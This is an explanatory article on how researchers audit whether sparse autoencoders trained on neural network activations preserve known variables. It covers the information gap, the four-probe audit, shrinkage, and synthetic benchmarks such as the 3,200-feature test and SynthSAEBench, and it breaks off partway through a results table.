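# Auditing sparse autoencoder completeness against variables with known ground truth

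## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it means for one to be complete

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity using a few active units from a dictionary of thousands, and researchers then try to describe what each unit responds to. Most SAE work is on language models, but researchers have also trained SAEs on networks that play board games, predict protein structure or reconstruct neutrino directions.

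Such a list can mislead if something important is missing from it, and gaps are hard to find. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, point out that nobody has a list of a language model's "true" features to compare an SAE against. Researchers can instead pick a variable whose value they already know on every input, such as the first letter of a word or the piece on a chess square, and check whether the SAE's list still contains it. The known variable stands in for concepts that nobody specified in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering such concepts. Labels let researchers count the known variables that an SAE misses, but not the unspecified concepts.

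### Activations, features and superposition

For each token (a word or piece of a word) or other input, a neural network holds a vector of numbers at each layer. This vector is the activation, written X below. A feature is a property that the network represents in the activation, for instance that the text is in French. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activation is roughly the sum of those directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature:

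X ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the hypothesis requires only the step from features to activation to be linear; a feature may itself be a complicated nonlinear function of the input.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five features through a two-dimensional layer and then recover them. When the features were always active, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, the networks stored more than two along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up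 a little of every feature that overlaps with it.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, in which two independent on/off features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. h is 1 when only the first feature is on and −1 when only the second is on. A readout that takes the positive part of h as f₁ and the negative part as f₂ is wrong only when both are on. If each feature is on with probability p, this readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% when p is 1%. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are. So a network can store a feature in a form that a simple nonlinear readout recovers and a linear one does not.

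### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is a nonlinear reader of this kind, with a few thousand outputs in place of two. Its encoder turns the activation into a code Z, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation X̂, the reconstruction:

Z = σ(W(X − b) + c)

X̂ = DZ + b

W and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of Z is a latent. Each latent's direction is one column of D, and the columns together make up the dictionary. The reconstruction error, E = X − X̂, is what the decoder fails to reproduce. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the general training loss as the squared length of E, plus a penalty on codes with too much activity, plus in some designs an auxiliary term that stops latents from becoming permanently inactive. No term in the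 loss refers to the network's features. The hope is that the sparsest accurate description of an activation will be the one in terms of those features.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the recipe to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in the layer they studied. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. They deliberately chose a weak encoder because they worried that stronger algorithms for finding sparse codes might recover features that the network itself cannot access. This choice can reduce completeness, because an encoder with a single matrix can miss a feature even when its direction is in the dictionary.

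Later designs differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse:

- An L1 SAE adds the sum of the latents' values to the loss, which pushes many latents to zero and makes the rest too small.
- A TopK SAE has no penalty; it keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE applies the same budget to a whole batch of inputs, so that one input can use more latents than another.
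- A JumpReLU SAE learns thresholds below which latents stay at zero.
- A Matryoshka SAE adds up the loss over nested portions of the dictionary, so that the first latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and general concepts tend to settle there.
- A matching pursuit SAE has no encoder matrix. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the step on the remainder k times.

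Trained SAEs are usually reported with two numbers, L0 and explained variance. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, 1 − (mean of ‖E‖²)/(variance of X), where 1 is perfect. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) uses terms from communication theory, in which L0 is the rate of the message and the mean squared error is its distortion. Neither L0 nor explained variance measures how well an SAE captures a particular variable. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a single score that would show whether an SAE was working, and had "yet to find anything satisfactory".

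### How a variable can vanish at 99.9% explained variance

Suppose a variable V is on for 1% of inputs and, when on, adds 3 units to the activation along one direction. Its contribution has a variance of 3² × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.089. If the activations have a total variance of 100, V accounts for about 0.09% of it. An SAE that leaves V out but reproduces everything else perfectly will explain about 99.91% of the variance.

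V can still be easy to read from the activation. Suppose the activation has 1,000 dimensions, with the rest of the variance spread evenly over them. Each direction then has a variance of about 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a step of 3 is more than nine standard deviations above the background. A linear probe, a simple supervised model that learns from labelled examples to predict V from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, would almost never be wrong. Real activations do not spread their variance so evenly, and V would be harder to read in a direction with more background variance. But explained variance and probe accuracy have little to do with each other. V's share of explained variance depends on how often and how strongly V changes the activation, while probe accuracy depends on how large that change is relative to the other variation along V's direction.

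A sparse autoencoder with a narrow dictionary is likely to leave out V. A latent that represents V recovers 0.089 units of variance, while one that represents a feature of equal size that is on for 20% of inputs recovers 1.44, sixteen times as much. When there are not enough latents for both, training will produce one for the more common feature.

Even a very good SAE can leave enough variance unexplained to allow a loss of this size. The main dictionary in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reached an explained variance of 0.994, and the missing 0.6% is more than six times V's share in the example. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction changed the model's estimate of a neutrino's direction by an average of 0.65°, compared with 56° for replacing it with its mean. This is strong evidence that the SAE preserved what the model needs for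 its main task on a typical input. But the SAE could lose a variable that matters once in a hundred inputs, or to some other output, without much effect on the explained variance or the average change in direction.

### Four meanings of "complete"

So the question has to be put one variable at a time, and for a single V it still has four different answers.

*Direction match* means that one direction in the dictionary points along V's direction. Checking this requires knowing V's true direction, which researchers know for certain only when they built the activations themselves. Recovery scores on synthetic data measure direction match.

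*Single-latent match* means that one latent is active exactly when V holds. Anyone who reads an SAE by looking up the labels of its active latents relies on this.

*Information* means that the whole code, with all latents taken together, still settles the value of V, whether or not any one latent does.

*Control* means that editing the latents changes V inside the network and affects later layers and the output as a real change in V would.

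An SAE can pass on one of these and fail on another. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) found this in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. The known variables were local shapes of the protein chain (helix, strand and coil). A probe on the activation detected helices with an F1 score of 0.85, and the best single latent scored 0.73. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. For strands, the probe scored 0.82 and the best latent 0.51. A probe on all the latents recovered about 97% of the activation probe's F1 in the trunk, the first part of the model, and about 82% in the diffusion part that follows. Steering along the coil probe's direction changed how much coil the model produced, but steering with the best coil latent did not. In the trunk, the SAE was therefore close to complete on information but well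 short of it on single-latent match and control.

Ordinary SAE training does nothing to prevent this. *AlignSAE* (2025) measured how far a concept belongs to one latent by taking the difference between the information that the best and second-best latents carry about it, then dividing by the concept's entropy. On six concepts, an SAE trained with concept labels scored 0.173 and a standard one scored 0.000. *AlignSAE* attributes the zero to the lack of labels, without which nothing in training pushes a latent to specialise in a given concept, and the information spreads over many latents. But the score would also be zero if two latents were equally informative or if the code contained no information about the concept, so it can't be used to distinguish a scattered variable from a lost one. Feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some cases because a more specific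 latent carries its meaning there, also spoils the single-latent match and may leave the information intact. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that an inactive latent does not mean the information is absent.

Testing control requires care. To change a code from Z to Z′, a researcher can feed the network DZ′ + b, but this also deletes the reconstruction error, which may itself change the network's behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding D(Z′ − Z) to the original activation instead, which leaves the error in place. Even then, a successful edit shows only that the edit works, not that the network normally uses the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a case from Makelov and colleagues in which editing a direction changed a model's answer through a pathway that was dormant until the edit. Conversely,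 a network may use a feature and still behave the same without it, because a second pathway has the same effect.

### The information gap

Of the four meanings, information has an exact definition that does not depend on how V is laid out among the latents. The mutual information I(V;X) is the number of bits by which knowledge of X reduces uncertainty about V. The information gap is what the SAE's code loses:

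gap = I(V;X) − I(V;Z)

The gap I(V;X) − I(V;Z) cannot be negative. The encoder computes Z from X alone, so X and Z together contain no more information about V than X does, and I(V;X) = I(V;X,Z). The chain rule for mutual information splits the right-hand side into I(V;Z) + I(V;X|Z), where the second term is the information X adds about V once Z is known. The gap therefore equals I(V;X|Z), which cannot be negative because an additional observation never increases uncertainty on average. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) state in general form in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*: no computation on data can raise its mutual information with another variable. Peng and colleagues write that a reconstruction holds strictly less information than the activation, but the inequality allows the gap to be zero for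 a particular variable. An audit is a search for variables where the gap is positive.

The gap also cannot exceed the total uncertainty in V. For the variable that is on 1% of the time, that is only 0.081 bits, so it is better to report the gap as a fraction of I(V;X) than in bits.

Nobody can measure the gap directly on real activations. Mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions, as Xu and colleagues note, and it counts information that no practical reader could extract. An encrypted message, for example, has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text does. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a representation that assigns every sentence its own arbitrary integer has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as a language model's activation does. By the same reasoning,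 an SAE whose code stored V in the seventh decimal place of some latent would have no gap.

Researchers therefore use probes, which measure what Xu and colleagues call usable information, meaning how well a model from a chosen family, such as linear models, can predict V. Usable information is much easier to estimate, but processing can increase it, as decryption does. In the example of two features that share one number, an SAE with the latents ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) loses nothing, since their difference is h, so the information gap is exactly zero. A linear probe on h explains 50% of the variance of f₁, but a linear probe on the two latents explains at least 99% of it when each feature is on 1% of the time. If the gap were measured with linear probes, it would seem to be large and negative.

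A positive difference between two probes' scores also does not give the gap. Each score is only a lower bound on the information in the probe's input, because a better probe might find more, and the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference between the true values. A code with tens of thousands of latents also gives a probe far more ways to overfit than an activation with a few thousand entries does. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) addresses this by training its SAE probes on a small subset of the latents, on the hypothesis that a few latents encode the concept. If V is spread thinly over many latents, these probes will underestimate how much information about V the code contains.

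### Four probes on one variable

The basic audit trains a separate probe on each of the activation X, the latents Z, the reconstruction X̂ and the error E, using the same kind of probe and the same labelled examples each time. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the probe ranks a random example where V holds above a random example where it does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

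Two identities help interpret the results of linear probes. The first is X = X̂ + E, so any weighted sum of the activation's entries equals the same weighted sum over the reconstruction plus the same weighted sum over the error. Whatever a linear probe reads in the activation must therefore come from the reconstruction, the error, or both. The second is X̂ = DZ + b, so any linear probe on the reconstruction is equivalent to a linear probe on the latents. With enough data, probes on the latents should therefore never do worse than probes on the reconstruction.

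| Activation | Latents | Reconstruction | Error | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | low | The network may not represent V, or may represent it in a form that this probe cannot read. The result is no verdict on the SAE. |
| low | high | any | any | The encoder has made V easier to read, as with two features in one dimension. |
| high | high | high | low | The code keeps V. Whether a single latent does is a separate test. |
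| high | low | low | high | The SAE has lost V, at least for readers of this kind. |
| high | high | low | any | The latents carry V, but their directions overlap so much that decoding blurs it. |
| high | low | high | any | The probe on the latents has overfitted or trained badly. |
| high | high | high | high | The error holds either a copy of what the latents have or something extra. |

The scores are rarely clearly high or low, and they depend on the data. Smith and colleagues probed Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, for harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the activation was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts it hadn't been trained on. Applying the probe to the reconstruction from a publicly released SAE lowered the score by 0.0018 on test prompts like those in training and by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts and jailbreaks, so an audit that used only familiar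 data would have missed nearly all of the loss.

In some cases, a variable is easier to detect from the error than from the reconstruction. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* used a known variable, whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. Detectors did worse on the reconstruction than on the activation, but recovered much of the lost signal from the error. They did better on the error than on the reconstruction in all ten model-SAE pairs, which covered six architecture families. Document length, activation size and word choice did not explain the pattern.

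### Why V in the error does not prove a loss

A high score on the error doesn't prove that the SAE has missed something, because the L1 penalty alone can leave part of a captured feature in the error. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction and the feature's true size is g. Training sets the latent's value z to minimise (g − z)² + λz, so z = g − λ/2. With g = 3 and λ = 0.6, the latent is active at 2.7 whenever V is on, and the remaining 0.3, a tenth of the feature, goes into the error.

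A tenth of the signal can be as easy to detect in the error as the whole signal is in the activation. If the SAE explains 99% of the variance, the background in the error has a hundredth of the variance it had in the activation, and hence a tenth of the standard deviation, so it has shrunk by the same factor as the signal. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, V still stands out from the background by more than nine standard deviations, and a probe on the error detects it perfectly even though the matching latent never misses a case. This matters for control because an edit that sets the latent to zero and keeps the error leaves 0.3 of V in the activation.

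Shrinkage of this order is common in L1 SAEs. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) credits Wright and Sharkey with the general formula, in which each feature shrinks more as the penalty grows. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measures the effect with a ratio that is 1 for an unbiased SAE and lower for one whose reconstructions are too small. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) found ratios of about 0.98 for SAEs on a chess model and about 0.80 on an Othello model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested the cause by freezing an L1 SAE's choice of latents and refitting only their values. The refit raised the values by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. The same refit did not change the average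 value in a TopK SAE.

TopK SAEs can leave copies too, because a latent's direction may not exactly match the true one. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.95, which most researchers would count as a match, even the best possible value for the latent leaves a remainder 31% as long as the feature itself.

An auditor needs to know whether the error adds any usable information to the latents. Hewitt and colleagues devised conditional probing to answer this kind of question. One probe receives the baseline and the new representation together, another receives the baseline with zeros in place of the new representation, and the difference between their scores measures what the new representation contributes. In their experiments, the baseline was the identity of the word. Ordinary comparisons suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers of the language model RoBERTa.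 Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word's identity was fading.

For an SAE, the baseline is Z and the addition is E. The resulting score corresponds exactly to the information gap, I(V;E|Z) = I(V;X|Z), because Z determines X̂, and given X̂, E and X can each be computed from the other. The score also avoids the spurious negative gaps, because a probe given both Z and E can always ignore E, so only overfitting can push the difference below zero. Adding the error gains nothing for the feature that the L1 penalty shrank by a tenth, and very nearly the full 0.081 bits for the variable that the SAE dropped at 99.91% explained variance.

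## Random activations built from 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which every true direction is known. They drew 3,200 random unit vectors in a 100-dimensional space to represent features. To make each activation, they switched on a random set of features, averaging 20 at a time, and summed their vectors, each scaled by a value of around 1. In one version of the data, every feature is on equally often, in 0.625% of activations. In the other, the rates have a long tail, from about 6% down to 3 in a million, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

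Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on each version. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, exactly the right size and sparsity, which are unknown for real models. The features were also independent of one another, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger benchmark includes hierarchy and correlation.

The recovery score for a feature is its best cosine with any direction in the dictionary:

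recovery(dᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, Dⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction and Dⱼ is the direction of latent j, so the score measures only how well directions match. Korznikov and colleagues took it from Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, who tested SAEs with much smaller dictionaries on toy data in 2022. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given feature, so a cosine above 0.8 would essentially never occur by chance.

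### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

With equal rates, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

An SAE can explain two thirds of the variance with almost no correct directions because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space densely enough to approximate nearly anything. Even in a random dictionary unrelated to the true features, the best direction has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given activation, so subtracting that latent's contribution removes 0.35², or 12%, of the squared length. Twenty such steps leave about 0.88²⁰, or 8%. Matching pursuit could therefore explain roughly 90% of the variance with this dictionary at an L0 of 20, so an explained variance of 0.67 is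 not evidence here that an SAE has recovered the true features.

With long-tailed rates, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, consistent with theories that SAEs learn features in order of prevalence. An SAE can ignore the rare features and lose little explained variance, because the most frequent 43% of features account for almost 99% of the variance. All four dictionaries would probably lack the direction of a variable that is on once in 10,000 inputs.

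### What TopK's success says about training

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs differ only in how they apply the budget of 20 latents. A BatchTopK SAE can hold any dictionary that a TopK SAE can, and applying the budget across the batch should have suited this data slightly better, since the number of active features varied between activations. So BatchTopK's failure with equal rates can't be due to a lack of capacity.

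Two explanations remain. Training may have got stuck before reaching the true dictionary, or BatchTopK's loss may be just as low at some wrong dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit gives the optimiser less room to find alternative representations. To tell the two explanations apart, one could start training a BatchTopK SAE at the true dictionary. If it drifted away, the objective would be at fault rather than the search, and otherwise the reverse. Either way, the equal-rates result counts against particular training recipes more than against SAEs in general, since one recipe found nearly all the features.

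### A weak encoder and the amortisation gap

Even with a correct dictionary, an SAE needs an encoder that picks the right latents. The encoder applies the same matrix to every input, which takes much less compute than searching for the best sparse code for each input separately. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) proved that an SAE with the usual encoder always has this gap when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active at once. This holds even where compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees that a separate search would succeed.

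In a ReLU encoder, each latent's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so it contains the latent's own feature plus some leakage from every other active feature. The ReLU can remove negative leakage while the latent's own feature is off, but leakage changes the latent's value when that feature is on. To give the right value for every combination of features, the encoder would need zero leakage between every pair, which is impossible with more features than dimensions. If only one feature is ever on at a time, leakage never affects a latent whose own feature is on, which is why the two rare features that shared a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, caused so little trouble.

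Leakage is severe in the 3,200-feature data. Twenty active features, each with a cosine of around 0.1 to some other direction, produce a typical leakage of almost 0.5, compared with a signal of about 1. Even if the encoder used exactly the true directions, about fifty latents whose features were inactive would score higher than a typical active one. This is probably why TopK explained only 71% of the variance with long-tailed rates, even though the features it recovered account for nearly all of it.

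O'Neill and Klindt measured the gap on 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at once. When the methods were given the true dictionary, a multilayer encoder's codes correlated almost 10% better with the true codes than the SAE's did, and a separate search for each input did better still. Sparse coding runs this search during training too. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the SAE by more than 10% on the codes and about 10% on the directions.

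They also trained a multilayer encoder on GPT-2 and found its latents about as interpretable as an SAE's. This only partly addresses the concern that led Bricken and colleagues to choose a weak encoder, because a latent can be interpretable and still represent something the network never uses.

### A wrong dictionary is the larger problem

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated encoder faults from dictionary faults by keeping a trained SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for each input's sparse code. The codes barely improved. When FISTA used the true dictionary instead, it recovered the codes almost perfectly, from 50 features up to 10,000. They conclude that the learned dictionary is the limiting factor, because no search can find the right code when the dictionary's directions are wrong.

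Replacing the encoder throughout training helped only at small scale. With 100 features, the sparse coding method raised the correlation between its codes and the true ones from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. More data did not close the gap for SAEs. With 5,000 features, the sparse coding method learned a poor dictionary, with an average cosine of about 0.25 to the true directions.

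Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found a rule for when a search with the true dictionary starts to work. With k of N features active, it needs about 2k ln(N/k) dimensions. The 3,200-feature data has 100 dimensions but would need about 200, so even a search with the true dictionary would probably misread many of those activations. The SAE is therefore only part of the reason for poor codes on this data, but poor directions can be attributed to it, because the TopK results showed that an SAE can learn the correct ones.

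### Nine thousand known atoms

In *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026), Choi, Lim and colleagues compared SAEs with sparse coding on data that easily satisfies this rule. Each activation had 768 dimensions and about 60 active features, which they call atoms. They made 16 datasets by varying the number of atoms from 3,072 to 12,288 and the firing rates from equal to strongly long-tailed, and trained each method for five passes over a million activations. To score a dictionary, they paired every atom with a different latent and averaged the cosines. This is stricter than taking each atom's best cosine, because one latent can't count for two atoms.

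| Atoms | L1 SAE, equal rates | TopK SAE, equal rates | L1 SAE, longest tail | TopK SAE, longest tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.334 | 0.755 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 | 0.163 | 0.551 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 | 0.181 | 0.445 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 | 0.167 | 0.356 |

With 9,216 atoms and equal rates, TopK scored 0.227, not far above the roughly 0.1 expected from a random dictionary, and the L1 SAE did far better. When the rates had the longest tail, TopK was ahead at every dictionary size. So TopK's near-perfect result on 3,200 features doesn't make it the safer design in general. The two experiments differ in dimensions, number of active features and training, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Someone auditing a real model doesn't know which row or column of the table applies.

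Choi and colleagues then kept each trained dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues had done. With 3,072 atoms and equal rates, the correlation between the L1 SAE's codes and the true ones rose from 0.833 to 0.975. With 9,216 atoms, it rose from 0.555 to 0.672 for the L1 SAE and stayed at 0.048 for TopK. This explains the earlier disagreement, because a better encoder helps a great deal when the dictionary is nearly right but hardly at all when it is badly wrong.

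The paper's own method, ConSDL, searches for each input's code throughout training. It then re-estimates the values of the chosen latents without the sparsity penalty, which removes shrinkage. It also discourages similar latents from being active together. ConSDL recovered both directions and codes almost perfectly on all 16 datasets, so the data contained enough information to find the directions that the SAEs missed. But it is slow. With the largest dictionary for the language model Pythia-160M, it took 8.2 microseconds to encode one token, compared with 0.14 for an L1 SAE.

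The synthetic data also fit ConSDL's assumptions exactly, and real activations may not. On real activations, Choi and colleagues could only check whether training runs with different random seeds produced the same dictionary. ConSDL's runs agreed with an average cosine of 0.84, about 18% above the average for six SAE designs. On the synthetic data, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. Disagreement between seeds is therefore a useful warning, although a method can make the same mistake with every seed.

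### Would the usual tests notice a wrong dictionary?

Korznikov and colleagues next asked whether standard tests on real models would reveal this kind of failure. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, language models from Google and Meta, alongside three baselines with some parts fixed at random values:

- In the Frozen Decoder baseline, the dictionary stays random and only the encoder learns.
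- In the Frozen Encoder baseline, the encoder's matrix stays random, while the activation thresholds and the dictionary learn.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder baseline, the dictionary can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The evaluation included three tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. Sparse probing measures how well the best single latent, or the best five, predict a labelled concept such as a text's sentiment. Causal editing swaps latents between cities such as Paris and Tokyo, and aims to change the country the model gives for Paris without changing the language it gives. The editing score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves other facts.

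The paper's main claim is that the baselines match trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The full results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show that the probing and editing figures come from different baselines.

| | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
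|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across both models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, so it is too strong to say that the baselines match it. But the gaps are small given that the baseline dictionaries are partly or wholly random. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

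On Llama-3-8B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.53 on editing and the Soft-Frozen one scored 0.52. Both were close to the 0.485 scored by a JumpReLU baseline that had collapsed completely, explaining no variance and probing at chance. An edit that does nothing gets about half the possible score because it leaves all the other facts unchanged, so the editing scores are less informative than they look.

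The Soft-Frozen baseline is also not fully random, because training can move each latent partway toward a real feature. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a remaining component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which training can point anywhere. The latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that an exact match is nearly impossible under the constraint, but a partial match is still possible. Tightening the limit to 0.95 shrinks the free component to 0.31, yet the editing score was still 0.68, compared with 0.56 for a dictionary drawn the same way and then kept fixed.

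The baselines show that an SAE can score well without accurate directions, but not that trained SAEs have inaccurate ones. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgement of SAEs. They also infer that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simplified setup, because frozen TopK baselines scored close to trained TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. That inference goes too far, because if the scores can't distinguish a correct dictionary from a random one, they can't show that TopK's dictionary is wrong on real activations. The comparison on 9,216 atoms is better evidence that TopK's advantage depends on the setup.

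### Matched latents that never activate

A latent with an accurate direction may still be of little use if it doesn't activate when its feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested this in July 2026 on a toy network that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them. For each of the 22, it found the closest latent in a TopK SAE, presented the feature on its own, and deleted the latent to see whether the network's output changed.

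In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 features (77%) were "causally inert", but only one of those 17 had passed the cosine threshold of 0.90. The abstract nevertheless reports that up to 77% of the features that passed the threshold were inert. In a more carefully controlled re-run, 3 of 18 recovered features were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a good one. These rates are also uncertain, because each comes from a single training run, and the share of features that the poor SAE recovered rose from about 11% in the original runs to 82% in the re-run.

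The re-run showed that all five inert cases came from pairs of features that pointed in opposite directions. The SAE had learned one latent for each pair, and the score counted that latent as a match for both features because it ignored the sign of the cosine. The latent activated for the first feature but never for the second. Deleting the latent had no effect on the second feature, but pushing the latent's value below zero changed that feature strongly. An inert latent is therefore useless for detecting the feature but still works for steering it.

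Korznikov and colleagues' score keeps the sign of the cosine, so it would have counted these five features as missed, and TopK's 99.9% isn't undermined by this problem. Even a high signed cosine doesn't guarantee that the latent activates, because stronger latents can fill the top k. Checking this takes one pass of the encoder over inputs where the feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* ran this check on a published GPT-2 SAE with 83 labelled concepts. Only 7 concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never activated for its concept.

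## SynthSAEBench: 16,384 known features with hierarchy and correlation

In the 3,200-feature data, each feature turned on independently of the others. Real features are unlikely to be so independent, since any text about poodles is also about dogs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to include such dependencies while keeping every direction and value known. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

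### How the benchmark makes an activation

Each feature gets a random unit vector as its direction, and a short optimisation then pushes the directions apart. The average feature ends up with a cosine of about 0.15 to its nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.35 in the 3,200-feature data. Making an activation takes five steps:

1. Draw one normally distributed number per feature. The numbers are weakly correlated, and a typical pair has a correlation of about 0.05 in one direction or the other.
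2. Switch on every feature whose number exceeds its threshold. The thresholds determine how often each feature is on, from 40% of activations for the commonest to 0.05% for the rarest. The rates follow a Zipf distribution, with a few common features and a long tail of rare ones.
3. Apply the hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and the lowest level is three steps below the root. A child goes off if its parent is off. If several siblings are on, a random draw keeps one of them.
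4. Give each active feature a size, which averages 5 for the commonest features and 4 for the rarest. A child's size also grows and shrinks with its parent's.
5. Multiply each active feature's direction by its size, add up the results, and add a constant offset.

If the root of a tree stood for "dog", then "poodle" could only be on when "dog" was on, and never together with "beagle". The trees create by far the strongest dependence in the data. Changing the strength of the random correlations in step 1 had only small effects on the SAEs.

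An average activation has 34 active features. By the rule Barin-Pacela and colleagues found, a search with the true dictionary needs about 420 dimensions to recover such codes, so 768 should be plenty.

### Two scores, one for directions and one for activity

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the latents' directions match the features' directions. Like Choi and colleagues' score, it pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the cosines. It uses the pairs with the highest total cosine, regardless of sign. Suppose latent A has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with features 1 and 2, and latent B has cosines of 0.7 and 0.1. Pairing A with feature 1 leaves B with feature 2, for an average of 0.45. Pairing A with feature 2 and B with feature 1 gives cosines of 0.6 and 0.7, so the MCC is 0.65.

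F1 measures single-latent match. It takes the feature whose direction is closest to a latent's and asks whether the two are active on the same inputs. Suppose the feature is on in 100 activations, and the latent is active on 120, including 90 of those 100. Its precision is 90/120, or 0.75, and its recall is 90/100, or 0.90. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

The benchmark reports the average over all latents. F1 also detects a latent that points opposite to a feature, which MCC would count as a match.

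Neither MCC nor F1 falls when a feature has no latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, so at least 12,288 features can't have one of their own. An SAE could leave out all of these features and still get perfect scores. That omission wouldn't be negligible, because about nine of the 34 features active on an average input are outside the 4,096 most common. The scores therefore measure how good the latents are, which is only part of completeness.

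### Better features or better reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on 200 million activations each.

| | F1, L0 of 20 | F1, L0 of 25 | MCC, L0 of 25 | Explained variance, L0 of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
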